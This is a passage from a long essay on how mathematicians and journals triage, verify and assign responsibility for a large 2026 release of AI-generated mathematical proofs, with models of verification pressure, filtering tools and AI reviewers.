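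Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said that just going through the roughly 40-page document of summaries was overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of formal proof, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area. Only seven seemed important to him, and only one was formally verified. He expected the community to take time to accept the results.

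Buzzard's count suggests that the formal proofs were spread unevenly, so the overall figure of 42 per cent may be a poor guide to any one field. It also illustrates triage, which means deciding which claims get scarce expert time. A specialist had to look at 30 papers to find seven that deserved a careful reading, before starting to read any of them carefully.

### Doubt, refusal and astonishment

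Some mathematicians doubted that the proofs were right. Others saw no reason to spend time on them even if they were right. Many accepted the main results at once and were amazed. These reactions lead to different errors, though press reports tend to conflate them.

The doubters were mostly moderate. Sutherland expected most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried about the part of the release without formal proofs. He was more sceptical about how OpenAI had obtained the results, which is a separate question from whether the theorems are true. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, he says that until others can use the model and replicate the results, people should treat claims that a single agent solved problems in one attempt "as unverified".

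Expectations based on older systems probably added to the doubt. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers has said that AI went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher during 2026, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. An opinion based on the models available in spring would have been badly out of date by October.

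Bad writing was another cause of refusal. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A senior colleague of Lee's tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". Quality varied, though. Hector Pasten, a number theorist in Chile, thought the papers he had looked at cited other people's work better.

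These complaints go against the first section's expectation that an AI system will present its claims well. The model produced a large volume of professionally formatted papers, but many were as hard to follow as Ramanujan's early articles. Like the work of historical outsiders, these papers risked failing to convince experts even when their arguments were correct.

Anger at OpenAI was another cause. In September the company had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Two mathematicians working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, then signed an open letter objecting to how AI companies were treating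 the subject. After the October release, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The group said that publishing 700 files at once was a demonstration of power and not of scholarship.

The set theorist Asaf Karagila had reasons of both kinds. One of the manuscripts settles a question he is known for by showing that the Partition Principle does not imply the axiom of choice. (The principle says, roughly, that nobody can divide a set into more pieces than it has elements.) He had promised a bottle of whisky for a solution, but announced in *Blog posts from 2026* (Karagila, 2026) that OpenAI's chief executive would not get it. He had not read the Lean proof and did not intend to. On 14 November he wrote that most people he had talked to, inside and outside set theory, were in no rush to read the papers, and that some were debating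 whether mathematicians needed to decipher them at all.

Most of those who were astonished had made up their minds within a day or two. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote of the zeta function result, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal." Steven Strogatz compared the new bound on the cost of matrix multiplication to Bob Beamon's long jump, which beat the world record by more than half a metre. Michael Douglas of Harvard saw the start of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. A researcher at Anthropic, a direct competitor with less reason than OpenAI to praise the release, called it "obviously the most significant moment in mathematical history".

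Nobody reads 199 pages of new number theory in a day, so this acceptance came before a full human check. It was still reasonable for the zeta function result, which came with a formal proof. Leech and colleagues point out that the result's formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard library's definition of the function. An expert can compare that statement with the theorem in minutes. Accepting a result that quickly without a formal proof would mean trusting the model or the company.

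The newsletter thezvi argues for such trust on the grounds that plenty of mathematicians would love to catch OpenAI in a mistake, so they would have found far more errors by now if the proofs were bad. This is a good argument for the famous results, which attract hostile and capable readers. It is much weaker for the rest, because a low number of known errors is reassuring only if people have looked, and Karagila's report suggests that many did not. Three rejected papers would mean an error rate of 0.4 per cent if people had read all 722 closely, but 10 per cent if they had read only 30.

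### Correct proofs that nobody has digested

Leaving a correct proof unread makes more sense if correct proofs are no longer scarce. Terence Tao, whom many consider the leading living mathematician, had raised this in a lecture on 26 July, using the phrase "proof indigestion". As Marcus summarises it, AI may produce a great deal of mathematics that is true but not necessarily useful. Tao also distinguished solving open problems from building theory. Marcus, writing in August, saw no evidence yet that OpenAI's system could build theory.

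The argument rests on the fact that a person who solved a famous problem had usually worked on it for years and, by the end, understood why the theorem was true. That person could lecture on it, teach students the method and suggest where else it might work, so a journal that rewarded the proof got the understanding as well. A model that works for three hours supplies only the proof. Someone then has to work at human speed to understand it, and for a specialised result only a few dozen people in the world may be able to.

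OpenAI seems to accept at least part of this. It promised to explain its results better in future releases and to fund workshops and conferences on understanding the major ones. Tao's response to the release was less friendly, since he shared the Association for Human Mathematics' statement.

For the biggest results, the worry looks overstated. Leech and colleagues could point to a follow-up paper on the zeta function result within four days, and four other papers in the release cite that result. Mathematicians have always used theorems whose proofs they haven't studied, and a theorem can be useful long before it is well understood, provided people trust it.

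Because of that proviso, correctness still matters. More than 400 manuscripts had no formal proof, and the usual way to check those is still for a specialist to understand the argument. Even with a formal proof, someone has to understand the problem well enough to notice if the computer has checked the wrong statement. So Tao's point is strongest for results that have a formal proof and a statement that experts have confirmed, because the other results need the same few readers both to check them and to understand them.

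### One claim for eighteen years

Wegener first presented continental drift in 1912. Over the next 17 years he answered critics, dropped weak arguments and added new evidence. He published a fourth, revised edition of his book in 1929, the year before he died.

Persistence of this kind makes a claim less likely to be neglected. If each specialist who hears of a claim has a 10 per cent chance of examining it properly, the chance that nobody has done so is 90 per cent after one approach and 35 per cent after ten. Ramanujan also benefited from persistence, since Hardy was not the first mathematician he wrote to.

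The manuscripts in OpenAI's repository have no such advocate. Because the model is unreleased, a reader who gets stuck can't ask it to explain. OpenAI employs mathematicians, but they can hardly champion 372 results across every branch of the subject. The company can revise papers faster than any outsider could, and it repaired 14 manuscripts in about a day. But it chose which ones to repair, and a reader's objection to an obscure paper may wait much longer.

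Wegener defended his claim for eighteen years, which showed experts that he believed it and had probably heard the main objections. Cranks persist too, so this was poor evidence that the claim was true. But an outsider can give that much time to only one or two claims in a lifetime, so experts can tell which of his ideas he most wants them to examine. The average manuscript in the release took three hours of computing, and apart from the formal proofs, little in the release showed which results the claimant was most confident in.

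OpenAI's name helped its claims get attention, as persistence had for Wegener, though it also put some people off. Bauerschmidt looked at the texts because they came from OpenAI, and would have deleted them if they had come from a stranger.

### Which errors followed

The published figures had barely changed by the end of November. Infobae's article of 29 November still gives three withdrawals and 42 per cent of main results with formal proofs. A count of the manuscripts that specialists had read in full and confirmed would be more useful than either figure, but Lee notes that reviewing a long technical paper can take years, and less than two months had passed since the release.

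None of the mathematicians mentioned here examined a correct result and declared it wrong. The closest case involves GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, which described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination" when Lee asked it about the release. She doesn't identify the result, so it is unclear whether the older model was wrong. Specialists may also have rejected correct results in private. Unlike a referee, a specialist who skims a paper, decides that a lemma looks false and stops reading leaves no record of the rejection.

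False acceptance happened on a small scale, since OpenAI had presented the three withdrawn manuscripts as sound. The larger risk comes from totals that count unchecked proofs along with checked ones. Leech and colleagues report that the release includes claimed solutions to 90 of the 500 most important open problems, on a list ranked by AI systems. thezvi quotes someone who had two AI models rank the discoveries of the past three years, and in one of the rankings 81 per cent had come out on the day of the release. People who would never build on an unread paper may still repeat such totals and raise their estimate of how often the model is right.

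Neglect was the most common outcome, judging by what Karagila heard from colleagues, though that is one man's report. Mathematicians may have had the capacity to check the papers. If each of the roughly 420 manuscripts without a formal proof took a specialist two weeks, one person would need 16 years but 50 people would need about four months, and mathematics has far more than 50 specialists. But few people are suited to checking any given paper. They have their own research, many resent being asked, and few careers reward checking a company's proofs.

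The harm from this neglect depends on which results go unread. The famous ones got attention immediately. Any harm is probably among the less prominent results without formal proofs, where a correct theorem may sit in the repository until somebody needs it. That is still better than what happened to Semmelweis's first results, because a specialist can search a public archive years later, and a future AI system may check the proofs that people didn't.

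## Choosing which claims experts examine

Kevin Buzzard triaged OpenAI's October manuscripts in his area by hand. On a larger scale, triage usually has four steps. Claims arrive, and a filter that costs far less than an expert ranks them or discards some. Experts then examine what remains until their time runs out. Whoever runs the filter uses the experts' verdicts to adjust it.

Experts give verdicts only on claims that pass the filter, so its operators learn about the worthless claims it let through but almost never about the correct ones it screened out. If they adjust the filter on that evidence alone, they will keep making it stricter. A correct claim lost this way has been neglected, though the claimant will probably think it was rejected.

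### How much of the pile gets read

The model of You and colleagues, which gives the share of claims that reviewers can verify, rests on a quantity they call verification pressure:

pressure = claims per year × cost of checking one claim ÷ expert capacity per year

Experts can check every claim when the pressure is 1 or less. Above 1, they check only a fraction of the claims, equal to 1 divided by the pressure. Suppose a field receives 1,000 claims a year, each takes 20 hours to check, and its experts can spare 4,000 hours. Checking every claim would take 20,000 hours, five times what the experts can spare, so the pressure is 5. They therefore check a fifth of the claims, as in the earlier case of 200 out of 1,000.

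The cost term in the formula is the hours of work divided by how decisive the result is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Checking a hard proof may take months, but it nearly settles the question. A week on a noisy experiment that settles a tenth of the question counts the same as ten weeks of checking that settles it fully.

If reviewers check a share q of the papers and score the rest on how they look, the correlation between a paper's score and its real value is

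1 ÷ √(1 + (1 − q)² × r)

where r compares the errors in those superficial judgments with the real differences between papers (it is the ratio of their variances). At a pressure of 5, q is 0.2. The correlation is then 0.78 if r is 1, and 0.53 if r is 4.

Pressure on peer reviewers was already rising in ordinary publishing. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) reports that submissions to Elsevier's journals grew by about 20 per cent in a year, from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025. On one large submission system, the share of review invitations accepted fell from 43 per cent in 2018 to 22 per cent in 2024. Invitations more than doubled over that period, so people were agreeing to at least as many reviews as before, but not enough to keep up with demand.

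### Discarding wrong claims without losing right ones

A filter lowers the pressure by reducing the number of claims that reach experts. The danger is that it reduces the number of correct ones too. Nie and colleagues propose a one-sided rule: cap the share of valid claims that the filter may discard, at 5 per cent for example, and within that cap discard as many invalid claims as possible. The average number of expert reviews needed for each valid claim that survives is then

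1 + (1 − p)(1 − c) ÷ (p(1 − d))

where p is the share of claims that are valid, c is the share of invalid claims that the filter catches, and d is the share of valid claims that it discards.

Suppose 5 per cent of claims are valid and the filter wrongly rejects 5 per cent of those, the most it is allowed. If it also rejects 35.9 per cent of the invalid claims, experts review (0.95 × 0.641) ÷ (0.05 × 0.95), or about 12.8, invalid claims for each valid one, so they do 13.8 reviews per valid claim. If it rejects 62.3 per cent, they do about 8.5. With no filter, they would do 20.

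Both catch rates come from tests that Nie and colleagues ran on mathematical proofs. Their program, OSVerify, has two parts. The proposer, a language model, checks the whole solution and then smaller and smaller pieces of it, listing every error that might be fatal. The list usually includes minor errors and false alarms. The validator, often the same model with different instructions, is given the full solution and classifies one suspected error at a time as imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution.

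The validator gives 16 such verdicts on each suspected error. A solution's score is the largest number of "serious" verdicts for any one suspected error, and OSVerify discards the solution if its score reaches a set threshold. The idea is that checking a specific accusation is easier than finding a fault somewhere in a long argument.

The researchers compared OSVerify with voting, in which a model judges 16 times whether the whole solution is right and the votes are counted. On 94 solutions to research-level problems from the First Proof collection, voting caught 35.9 per cent of the invalid solutions under the 5 per cent cap. OSVerify caught 58.0 per cent, and 62.3 per cent after the researchers trained the validator on examples of serious and harmless errors. They chose fairly weak models to imitate a filter that could not have solved the problems itself, which is the position anyone filtering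 a superhuman system's claims will be in.

These figures are less reliable than they look. Only 35 of the 94 solutions were valid, so a 5 per cent cap allowed the filter to discard just one of them. The researchers also chose each threshold using the same solutions they tested it on, which inflates every method's results. They ran a fairer test on problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, setting the threshold with 100 separate valid solutions. In that test, the untrained OSVerify discarded 2 of 50 valid solutions and caught 45 of 58 invalid ones, while voting caught none. Its advantage over voting therefore seems real, though the fairer test involved much easier mathematics.

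The table applies the First Proof catch rates to 1,000 claims, of which 50 are valid. In this example, experts have time to review 200 claims and pick them at random from those that pass the filter.

| Filter | Valid claims passed | Invalid claims passed | Reviews per valid claim | Valid claims read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 20 | 10 |
| Voting, 5 per cent cap | 47.5 | 609 | 13.8 | 14.5 |
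| Voting, 10 per cent cap | 45 | 486 | 11.8 | 16.9 |
| OSVerify with trained validator, 5 per cent cap | 47.5 | 358 | 8.5 | 23.4 |

The best filter more than doubles the number of valid claims that experts read. It discards 2.5 valid claims, and another 24 pass but go unread because experts run out of time. When time is this short, a strict cap on discarded valid claims can reduce the number that experts read. With voting, loosening the cap from 5 to 10 per cent discards another 2.5 valid claims, but experts read 2.4 more because they waste fewer reviews on invalid ones. The trained version of OSVerify gains almost nothing from a looser cap. A strict cap makes most sense when discards are final but unread claims may still be reviewed the next year.

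Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify, this time with leading commercial models, on 11 OpenAI preprints. The only selection criterion they give is that each preprint claims to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics, so the result is weak evidence about OpenAI's papers in general. OSVerify found mistakes in all 11, which experts confirmed were real, but the main conclusions of all 11 still stood after revision. A filter that discarded every paper containing a real mistake would have thrown out 11 correct results. A triage filter therefore depends heavily on how well its validator can distinguish mistakes that undermine a paper's main conclusions from those that can be fixed.

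### When effort stops being a signal

Much of the screening in science used to happen before submission, because producing a plausible paper took expertise and months of work, which discouraged people with nothing to report. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, describes this effort as a rough filter that AI has weakened without making checking correspondingly easier. Ma doubts that better AI alone will restore the balance. Paper mills can keep using the cheapest system, and everyone who wants to rely on a plausible paper has to check it again, even though it only had to be produced once.

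Achim turns the idea into an economic model. Researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor doesn't. What the editor can see is a submission's scope, meaning roughly how ambitious and extensive it is, and more ambitious work gets deeper review. The arrangement works as long as weak researchers find it too expensive to produce ambitious-looking papers. A weak researcher will stick to a modest paper when

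benefit of the deeper review ≤ extra cost of producing the ambitious version

If a deeper review is worth 10 units of effort to a weak researcher and the ambitious version takes 12 more units to produce, imitating strong researchers isn't worthwhile. If AI then cuts the effort of producing every version by three-quarters, the extra effort falls to 3 units, and imitation becomes worthwhile.

The editor can respond by requiring ambitious papers to be much more extensive, until they are again hard enough to fake, but reviewers then have to read all the additional material. The editor can instead reduce the advantage of the deeper review from 10 to 3, but this moves scrutiny from strong work, where it would establish the most, to weak work.

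Achim proves that once papers are easy enough to produce, making them easier still never increases the knowledge that a fixed amount of reviewer time can establish, and may reduce it. This holds even if the editor responds as well as possible. Reviewers in the model volunteer because they want to contribute to science, so they may offer less time when it establishes less knowledge, which makes the loss worse. Easier production would not do this damage if the editor could observe quality directly. The number of researchers in the model never changes, so the harm comes entirely from losing a signal of quality and would add to any harm from sheer volume.

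The theorem's weak point is its assumption that AI makes papers easier to write but no easier to review. By late 2026 this was no longer quite true in mathematics, as OSVerify shows, and Achim's own analysis finds that better checking technology raises the amount of knowledge established. The theorem also gives only the direction of the effect, not the size of the loss. There is some evidence that the signal is fading, though. Achim cites a 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues, which found that more sophisticated writing went with a lower chance of publication in manuscripts written with the help of language models, but a higher chance in those people wrote unaided.

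An outsider's years of effort were a similar signal, but effort separates good claimants from bad ones only if it is harder for the bad ones. Wegener's years of persistence did not set him apart from a crank, who could have persisted just as easily. Ramanujan's letter was a better signal because a fraud could hardly have produced its formulae. The length of an AI system's manuscript is no such signal if a wrong proof costs the same few hundred dollars of computing as a right one. A formal proof is an exception, since no amount of computing will produce one for a false statement.

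### AI systems as first readers

The obvious remedy is to have AI systems do the first reading too. The AAAI-26 conference gave AI reviews to all 22,977 submissions in its main track. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, tested how good such reviews are. They took reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, written by the journals' referees and by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and split each review into individual criticisms. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms for correctness, significance and evidence.

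Of the criticisms GPT-5.2 made as a reviewer, 60.0 per cent were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2 per cent for the best human referee on each paper. But the three AI systems were wrong more often than the best referees. Between 81.9 and 86.2 per cent of their criticisms were correct, compared with 92.3 per cent of the referees'. Typical failings were failing to account for a subfield's conventions and treating minor points too severely, either of which could lead a filter to discard good work.

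The bigger problem is that the AI reviewers resembled one another. When Kim and colleagues compared single criticisms by two different reviewers of a paper, the two made the same point in about 21 per cent of pairs if both reviewers were AI systems, and in about 3 per cent if both were human. A single AI reviewer raised 26.9 per cent of the points that human referees had made. If three AI reviewers found those points independently, together they would raise about 61 per cent. They actually raised 46.3 per cent. (Part of the shortfall may arise simply because some points are harder to spot than others.)

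In Goldman's terms, a second and third AI reviewer add less evidence than two independent reviewers would, because AI reviewers would tend to pass the same wrong claims and discard the same right ones. One AI reviewer alongside two human referees seems a better use of the technology, particularly as no human referee had raised 26 per cent of the AI systems' criticisms, and about 82 per cent of those were correct.

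The study doesn't show how well AI reviewers would work as a filter. All 82 papers were good enough for the journals to publish, so the study couldn't measure how often an AI reviewer would discard a valid paper or pass a worthless one. The models were also about a year old by December 2026. Human verdicts aren't a very firm standard either. Kim and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which two committees independently judged the same papers. In both 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

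Experts also need to know which correct claims matter, and AI systems have been much worse at judging that. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model. Groups of four scored the proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored again. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 per cent of the time. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of how well AI agents carry out tasks.

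With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of models means little. The more informative result is that almost none of them did clearly better than guessing. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that the test gave neither the researchers nor the models a proper chance, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models did little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

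A more basic limitation is that the test measures agreement with people. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. You et al. make a similar point about AI reviewers trained to reproduce human scores. Those scores come from an overworked system, and a model that imitates them will repeat its mistakes. For now, an AI filter is easier to trust for finding errors than for judging importance.

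Another approach is to rank the remaining claims by what a check would add. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, suggest a priority score for each combination of a claim, a possible checker and a depth of checking:

priority ∝ fit × uncertainty × value × neglectedness × independence × marginal gain ÷ expected cost

Fit is how well the checker's skills suit the claim, and independence gives less weight to checkers who share a laboratory, a model or code with others. A theorem that nobody has checked therefore ranks ahead of one that five people have already skimmed. Zong and Zhang call the formula illustrative, and estimating seven quantities for every claim would take a lot of work. They also make the simpler proposal of labeling unread work "no qualified evaluation recorded", so that readers don't mistake neglect for rejection.

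### Fees, quotas and random checks

If easier production removed a cost that helped separate strong researchers from weak ones, journals could replace it with a submission fee. In Achim's model, the fee can separate them only if it rises with the paper's scope. A flat fee adds the same amount to the cost of a modest paper and an ambitious one, so it only keeps some people from submitting. In the example above, charging 8 units more for an ambitious paper would raise the cost of imitation from 3 to 11, which is again more than the benefit of 10. Strong researchers would still pay as long as the deeper review was worth enough to them.

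Most existing submission fees are flat. Achim cites a census of 500 economics journals in which 22.6 per cent charged for submissions, with a median fee of $143. Submitting all 722 of OpenAI's manuscripts at that price would have cost about $103,000, which the company could easily afford. Even a far smaller fee would have mattered to a clerk earning £20 a year, so this remedy falls hardest on the outsiders whom experts already tend to neglect.

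A quota is better for outsiders because someone with one paper loses nothing under a limit of ten a year, while a company with 372 results has to choose the ten it trusts most. Experts would then know which results the company trusts most, information that the October release mostly lacked. You et al. suggest something similar within a single paper, asking authors to name one primary claim and say how to verify it. However, a company can evade the quota by submitting under several names, and the results it holds back go unread unless it publishes them elsewhere.

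Companies could also pay experts for the time they spend checking the companies' claims. In Achim's model, a market price for reviewing removes the problem of hidden quality because each researcher pays the full cost of the checking they request. But Achim warns that paying by the hour or per report doesn't reward care or thoroughness. Reviewers paid by a company may also judge its claims too leniently, as seems to have happened in studies funded by drug companies.

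Random checks can deter authors from submitting fragile results. You and colleagues propose auditing a random sample of papers after acceptance for this purpose. In their model, authors divide their effort between being right and looking right, and the reward for looking right is proportional to 1 − q, the chance that nobody checks. At a pressure of 5, this chance is 80 per cent. If that reward is large enough, a rational author puts no effort into being right. Even rare audits make a fragile result risky to submit, provided that somebody suffers when the result fails. With an AI system, that has to be the developer or whoever submitted the paper.

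The other purpose is to find out what the filter discards, and random checks do this poorly. The best filter in the table discards 594 of the 1,000 claims. Suppose experts read 50 of these, chosen at random, and find none valid. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the discards could still include about 33 valid claims, or two-thirds of all the valid claims in the original 1,000.

An easier method is to run the filter on claims already known to be valid and count how many it discards, as Nie and colleagues did with their 100 Putnam solutions. But this measures the loss rate only for claims that resemble the known ones.

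### Claims without precedent

A field loses most when it discards a correct claim that resembles nothing before it, and there are reasons to expect filters to discard such claims first. A cap on the overall share of valid claims lost does little to protect them. If 4 per cent of valid claims are unprecedented, a filter could discard all of them, along with 1 per cent of the others, and still meet a 5 per cent cap. The operators can't easily set a separate cap for unprecedented claims, because they would need a good supply of known examples to test the filter on.

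Filters that look for errors have a subtler version of the problem. OSVerify instructs its proposer to flag a step if the proof depends on it and a competent reader could not fill the gap by standard methods, and to err towards flagging when this is clearly so. This is sensible for student work, but a correct proof can meet the same criteria if its author leaves out a step that seemed obvious to them but uses an idea nobody else has had. The validator may then clear the proof, provided it can follow the idea.

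The evidence on unprecedented ideas is mixed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature up to 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. Experts who didn't know who had written the proposals gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas matched no human paper. *IdeaTaste* takes this to mean that the ideas were weak, and most of them probably were. But hiding the author removes only prejudice against AI. Experts who marked down whatever looked unfamiliar, as American geologists did with continental drift, would also have rated these proposals lowest.

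Kim and colleagues' data can help separate the two explanations, though only for criticisms of papers, not for research ideas. AI criticisms that no human referee had raised were about as likely to be correct as those with a human counterpart (81.8 per cent compared with 84.4 per cent), but raters were less likely to call them highly significant (57.6 per cent compared with 63.5 per cent). If the same is true of scientific claims, filters that judge importance will lose more unprecedented claims than filters that only look for errors. Zong and Zhang's formula would share this weakness. It multiplies its factors, so a claim whose value experts underestimate tenfold gets a tenth of the priority it deserves.

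A field can guard against this by reserving some expert time for discarded claims, but experts would then review fewer valid claims overall. In the example with 200 reviews, moving 20 of them to random discards would mean reviewing about 2.3 fewer valid claims from the main queue and finding 0.08 among the discards. This is worthwhile only if a valid claim from the discards is worth about 28 times as much as an ordinary one. Continental drift obviously would have been worth that much, but most valid discards will be ordinary results that the filter misclassified.

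It would take less effort to keep everything the filter discards and run it through each new filter as AI improves. This would use some computing and almost no expert time, and a later model may easily follow an idea that an earlier one could not. The filters should come from different developers if possible, because the overlap among AI reviewers suggests that a second filter of the same kind would mostly discard the same claims.

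## Who answers for an AI system's claim

Experts have long decided what to read partly by the author's name. An AI system has no personal reputation to support its claims. Its developer, users and human co-authors can lend it some of theirs, but none of them can easily supply everything a scientist's own name does.

### What a reputation does

Jarczewski (2025), in *Wiser Together*, defines epistemic reputation as the standing that people, groups and institutions have in a community because of how others see their knowledge and reliability. He compares it to the signs in a metro system. Without signs, passengers get lost however good the trains are, and a society gets little use out of its experts if nobody can tell who they are. Reputation mostly summarizes two kinds of evidence on Goldman's list, track record and the opinion of other experts, so that each reader doesn't have to collect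 them. Jarczewski accepts that reputation can mislead by overrating the privileged and hiding newcomers. Ramanujan's lack of reputation hid his ability until Hardy wrote back.

Claimants with a reputation also have something to lose, and readers know who has to answer their objections. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* gives an example of both from Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, now a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he and a friend, Liam Price, believed was the first solution to an Erdős problem produced entirely by AI. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in 1977. Barreto admitted the mistake, called it "gut-wrenching" and asked everyone on the site to search the literature harder. By 4 January the pair had a solution to a different problem, and nobody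 could find an earlier one.

About a month earlier, Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company, had posted an argument he made without AI. Terence Tao replied that he had found a flaw, but van Doorn defended the argument and Tao came to agree with him. An outsider's correct claim survived a leading expert's objection because its author was there to answer it. A chatbot can also reply to objections, often well, but it has nothing at stake if the reply is wrong.

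### Trust and reliance

*We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) explains why it matters whether anyone has something at stake. It starts from the fact that much modern research needs teams in which no member can check everything. For example, a biologist may lack the training to check a statistician's work at all, and so has to trust the statistician.

Philosophers distinguish trust, which can be betrayed, from reliance, which can only be disappointed. A climber relies on a rope, but a scientist trusts a colleague not to invent data. Only someone who can answer for their conduct can betray trust. Peer review and record-keeping reduce the need for trust but do not remove it, because people still have to review and keep records honestly.

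On the accepted account of trust in science, scientists can rely on an instrument as long as some trustworthy person understands how it works and takes responsibility for it. Koskinen argues that many AI applications don't meet this condition because their computations are too fast and complex for anyone to follow. She considers three responses. Scientists could settle for measured reliability, treat the AI as a kind of agent that nobody can hold responsible, or treat a person and an AI together as one agent for which the person answers. She thinks none of these fits the accepted account.

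Koskinen's examples are simulations and image classifiers, which give a result without reasoning that people can follow. A mathematical proof is different because the reasoning that matters is on the page. Hardy didn't know how Ramanujan found his formulae either. Koskinen's problem therefore mostly disappears once specialists have understood a proof or a program has checked it. It remains for the October manuscripts that no specialist had understood and no program had checked, and for an AI system's report of an experiment that nobody else has repeated.

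### Lending a name

Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work (Computational Complexity, *Authorship in the AI Age*, 2026). Someone else therefore has to take responsibility for an AI system's claims.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in the plane can be the same distance apart. The paper's only listed author was "OpenAI". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI defended this by saying that the whole company had contributed and that it would be wrong to single out the people at the end of the process. That is a fair point about credit, but a reader with an objection needs a particular person who can explain the proof.

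OpenAI met that need by publishing a companion paper in which nine mathematicians commented on the proof. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation". His endorsement gave readers some reason to trust the proof, because he would have looked foolish if it had failed. But this approach doesn't scale well, since nine endorsements for each of October's 372 groups of results would have meant 3,348 endorsements.

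The person who prompts a model can put their name to its claim but often can't defend it. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets. He and Barreto found mathematicians willing to check the solutions, and both men became co-authors with Tao. Others skip that step. Bloom describes papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read, in which an AI wrote the proof, checked it and wrote it up.

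A human co-author who understands the argument can do everything a scientist's reputation normally requires, including giving the seminar. But this takes expert time, which is already scarce. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis under his own name after working on it with Claude. Few AI claims will have a co-author with that kind of expertise.

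### What a mistake costs

A model loses nothing by being wrong, so fear of public embarrassment can't make it careful, although training may. Its company does have something to lose, but perhaps not enough to make the company careful about the model's claims.

Suppose announcing a correct result brings a benefit G, and having to retract a wrong one brings a loss L. By the same reasoning as for an expert's acceptance threshold, someone who cares only about these two quantities should announce a result when it is correct with probability above L / (G + L).

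For a doctoral student, a public blunder might do nine times as much harm as a success does good, so the student should wait until 90 per cent sure. If a retraction does a company only a tenth as much harm as a success does good, the company should announce any claim with more than a 9 per cent chance of being right. Real companies care about other things too, and a run of retractions would increase the harm from each one. But releasing manuscripts in large batches reduces that harm, because three withdrawn out of 722 attract much less notice than one withdrawn alone.

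In October 2025, OpenAI mistakenly presented solutions as new when GPT-5 had found them in existing publications. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke first wrote about ten Erdős problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". The Decoder reports that most of the posts disappeared and that the researchers admitted their mistake.

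GPT-5 had done the literature search well. Tao thought such searches were the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. Weil, a manager, made the false claim, so anyone who judged the model by it was judging his description of its work.

Some of the penalty still fell on the model. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the blunder as the latest sign that the company's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". OpenAI seems to have learned from the embarrassment, because when it announced the unit distance result seven months later, it published comments from outside mathematicians, including Bloom. Shein (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, described the announcement as a test of the company's credibility.

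### Correct results, missing credit

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten more results from an internal version of its Astra model. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company wrote that it would be misleading to claim human authorship for proofs an AI had generated, but added, "we take responsibility for their correctness". This was a fairly safe promise because each argument came with a formal proof in Lean, but there was trouble over credit.

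One result improves the limit on how densely balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said its proof depended on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016. Another shows that some groups (a basic kind of algebraic structure) are not "sofic", meaning that simpler finite structures can't approximate them in a certain way. According to the Rényi Institute (2026), that proof relies on two central results by its researcher Gábor Kun, one of them with Andreas Thom. Thom still called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

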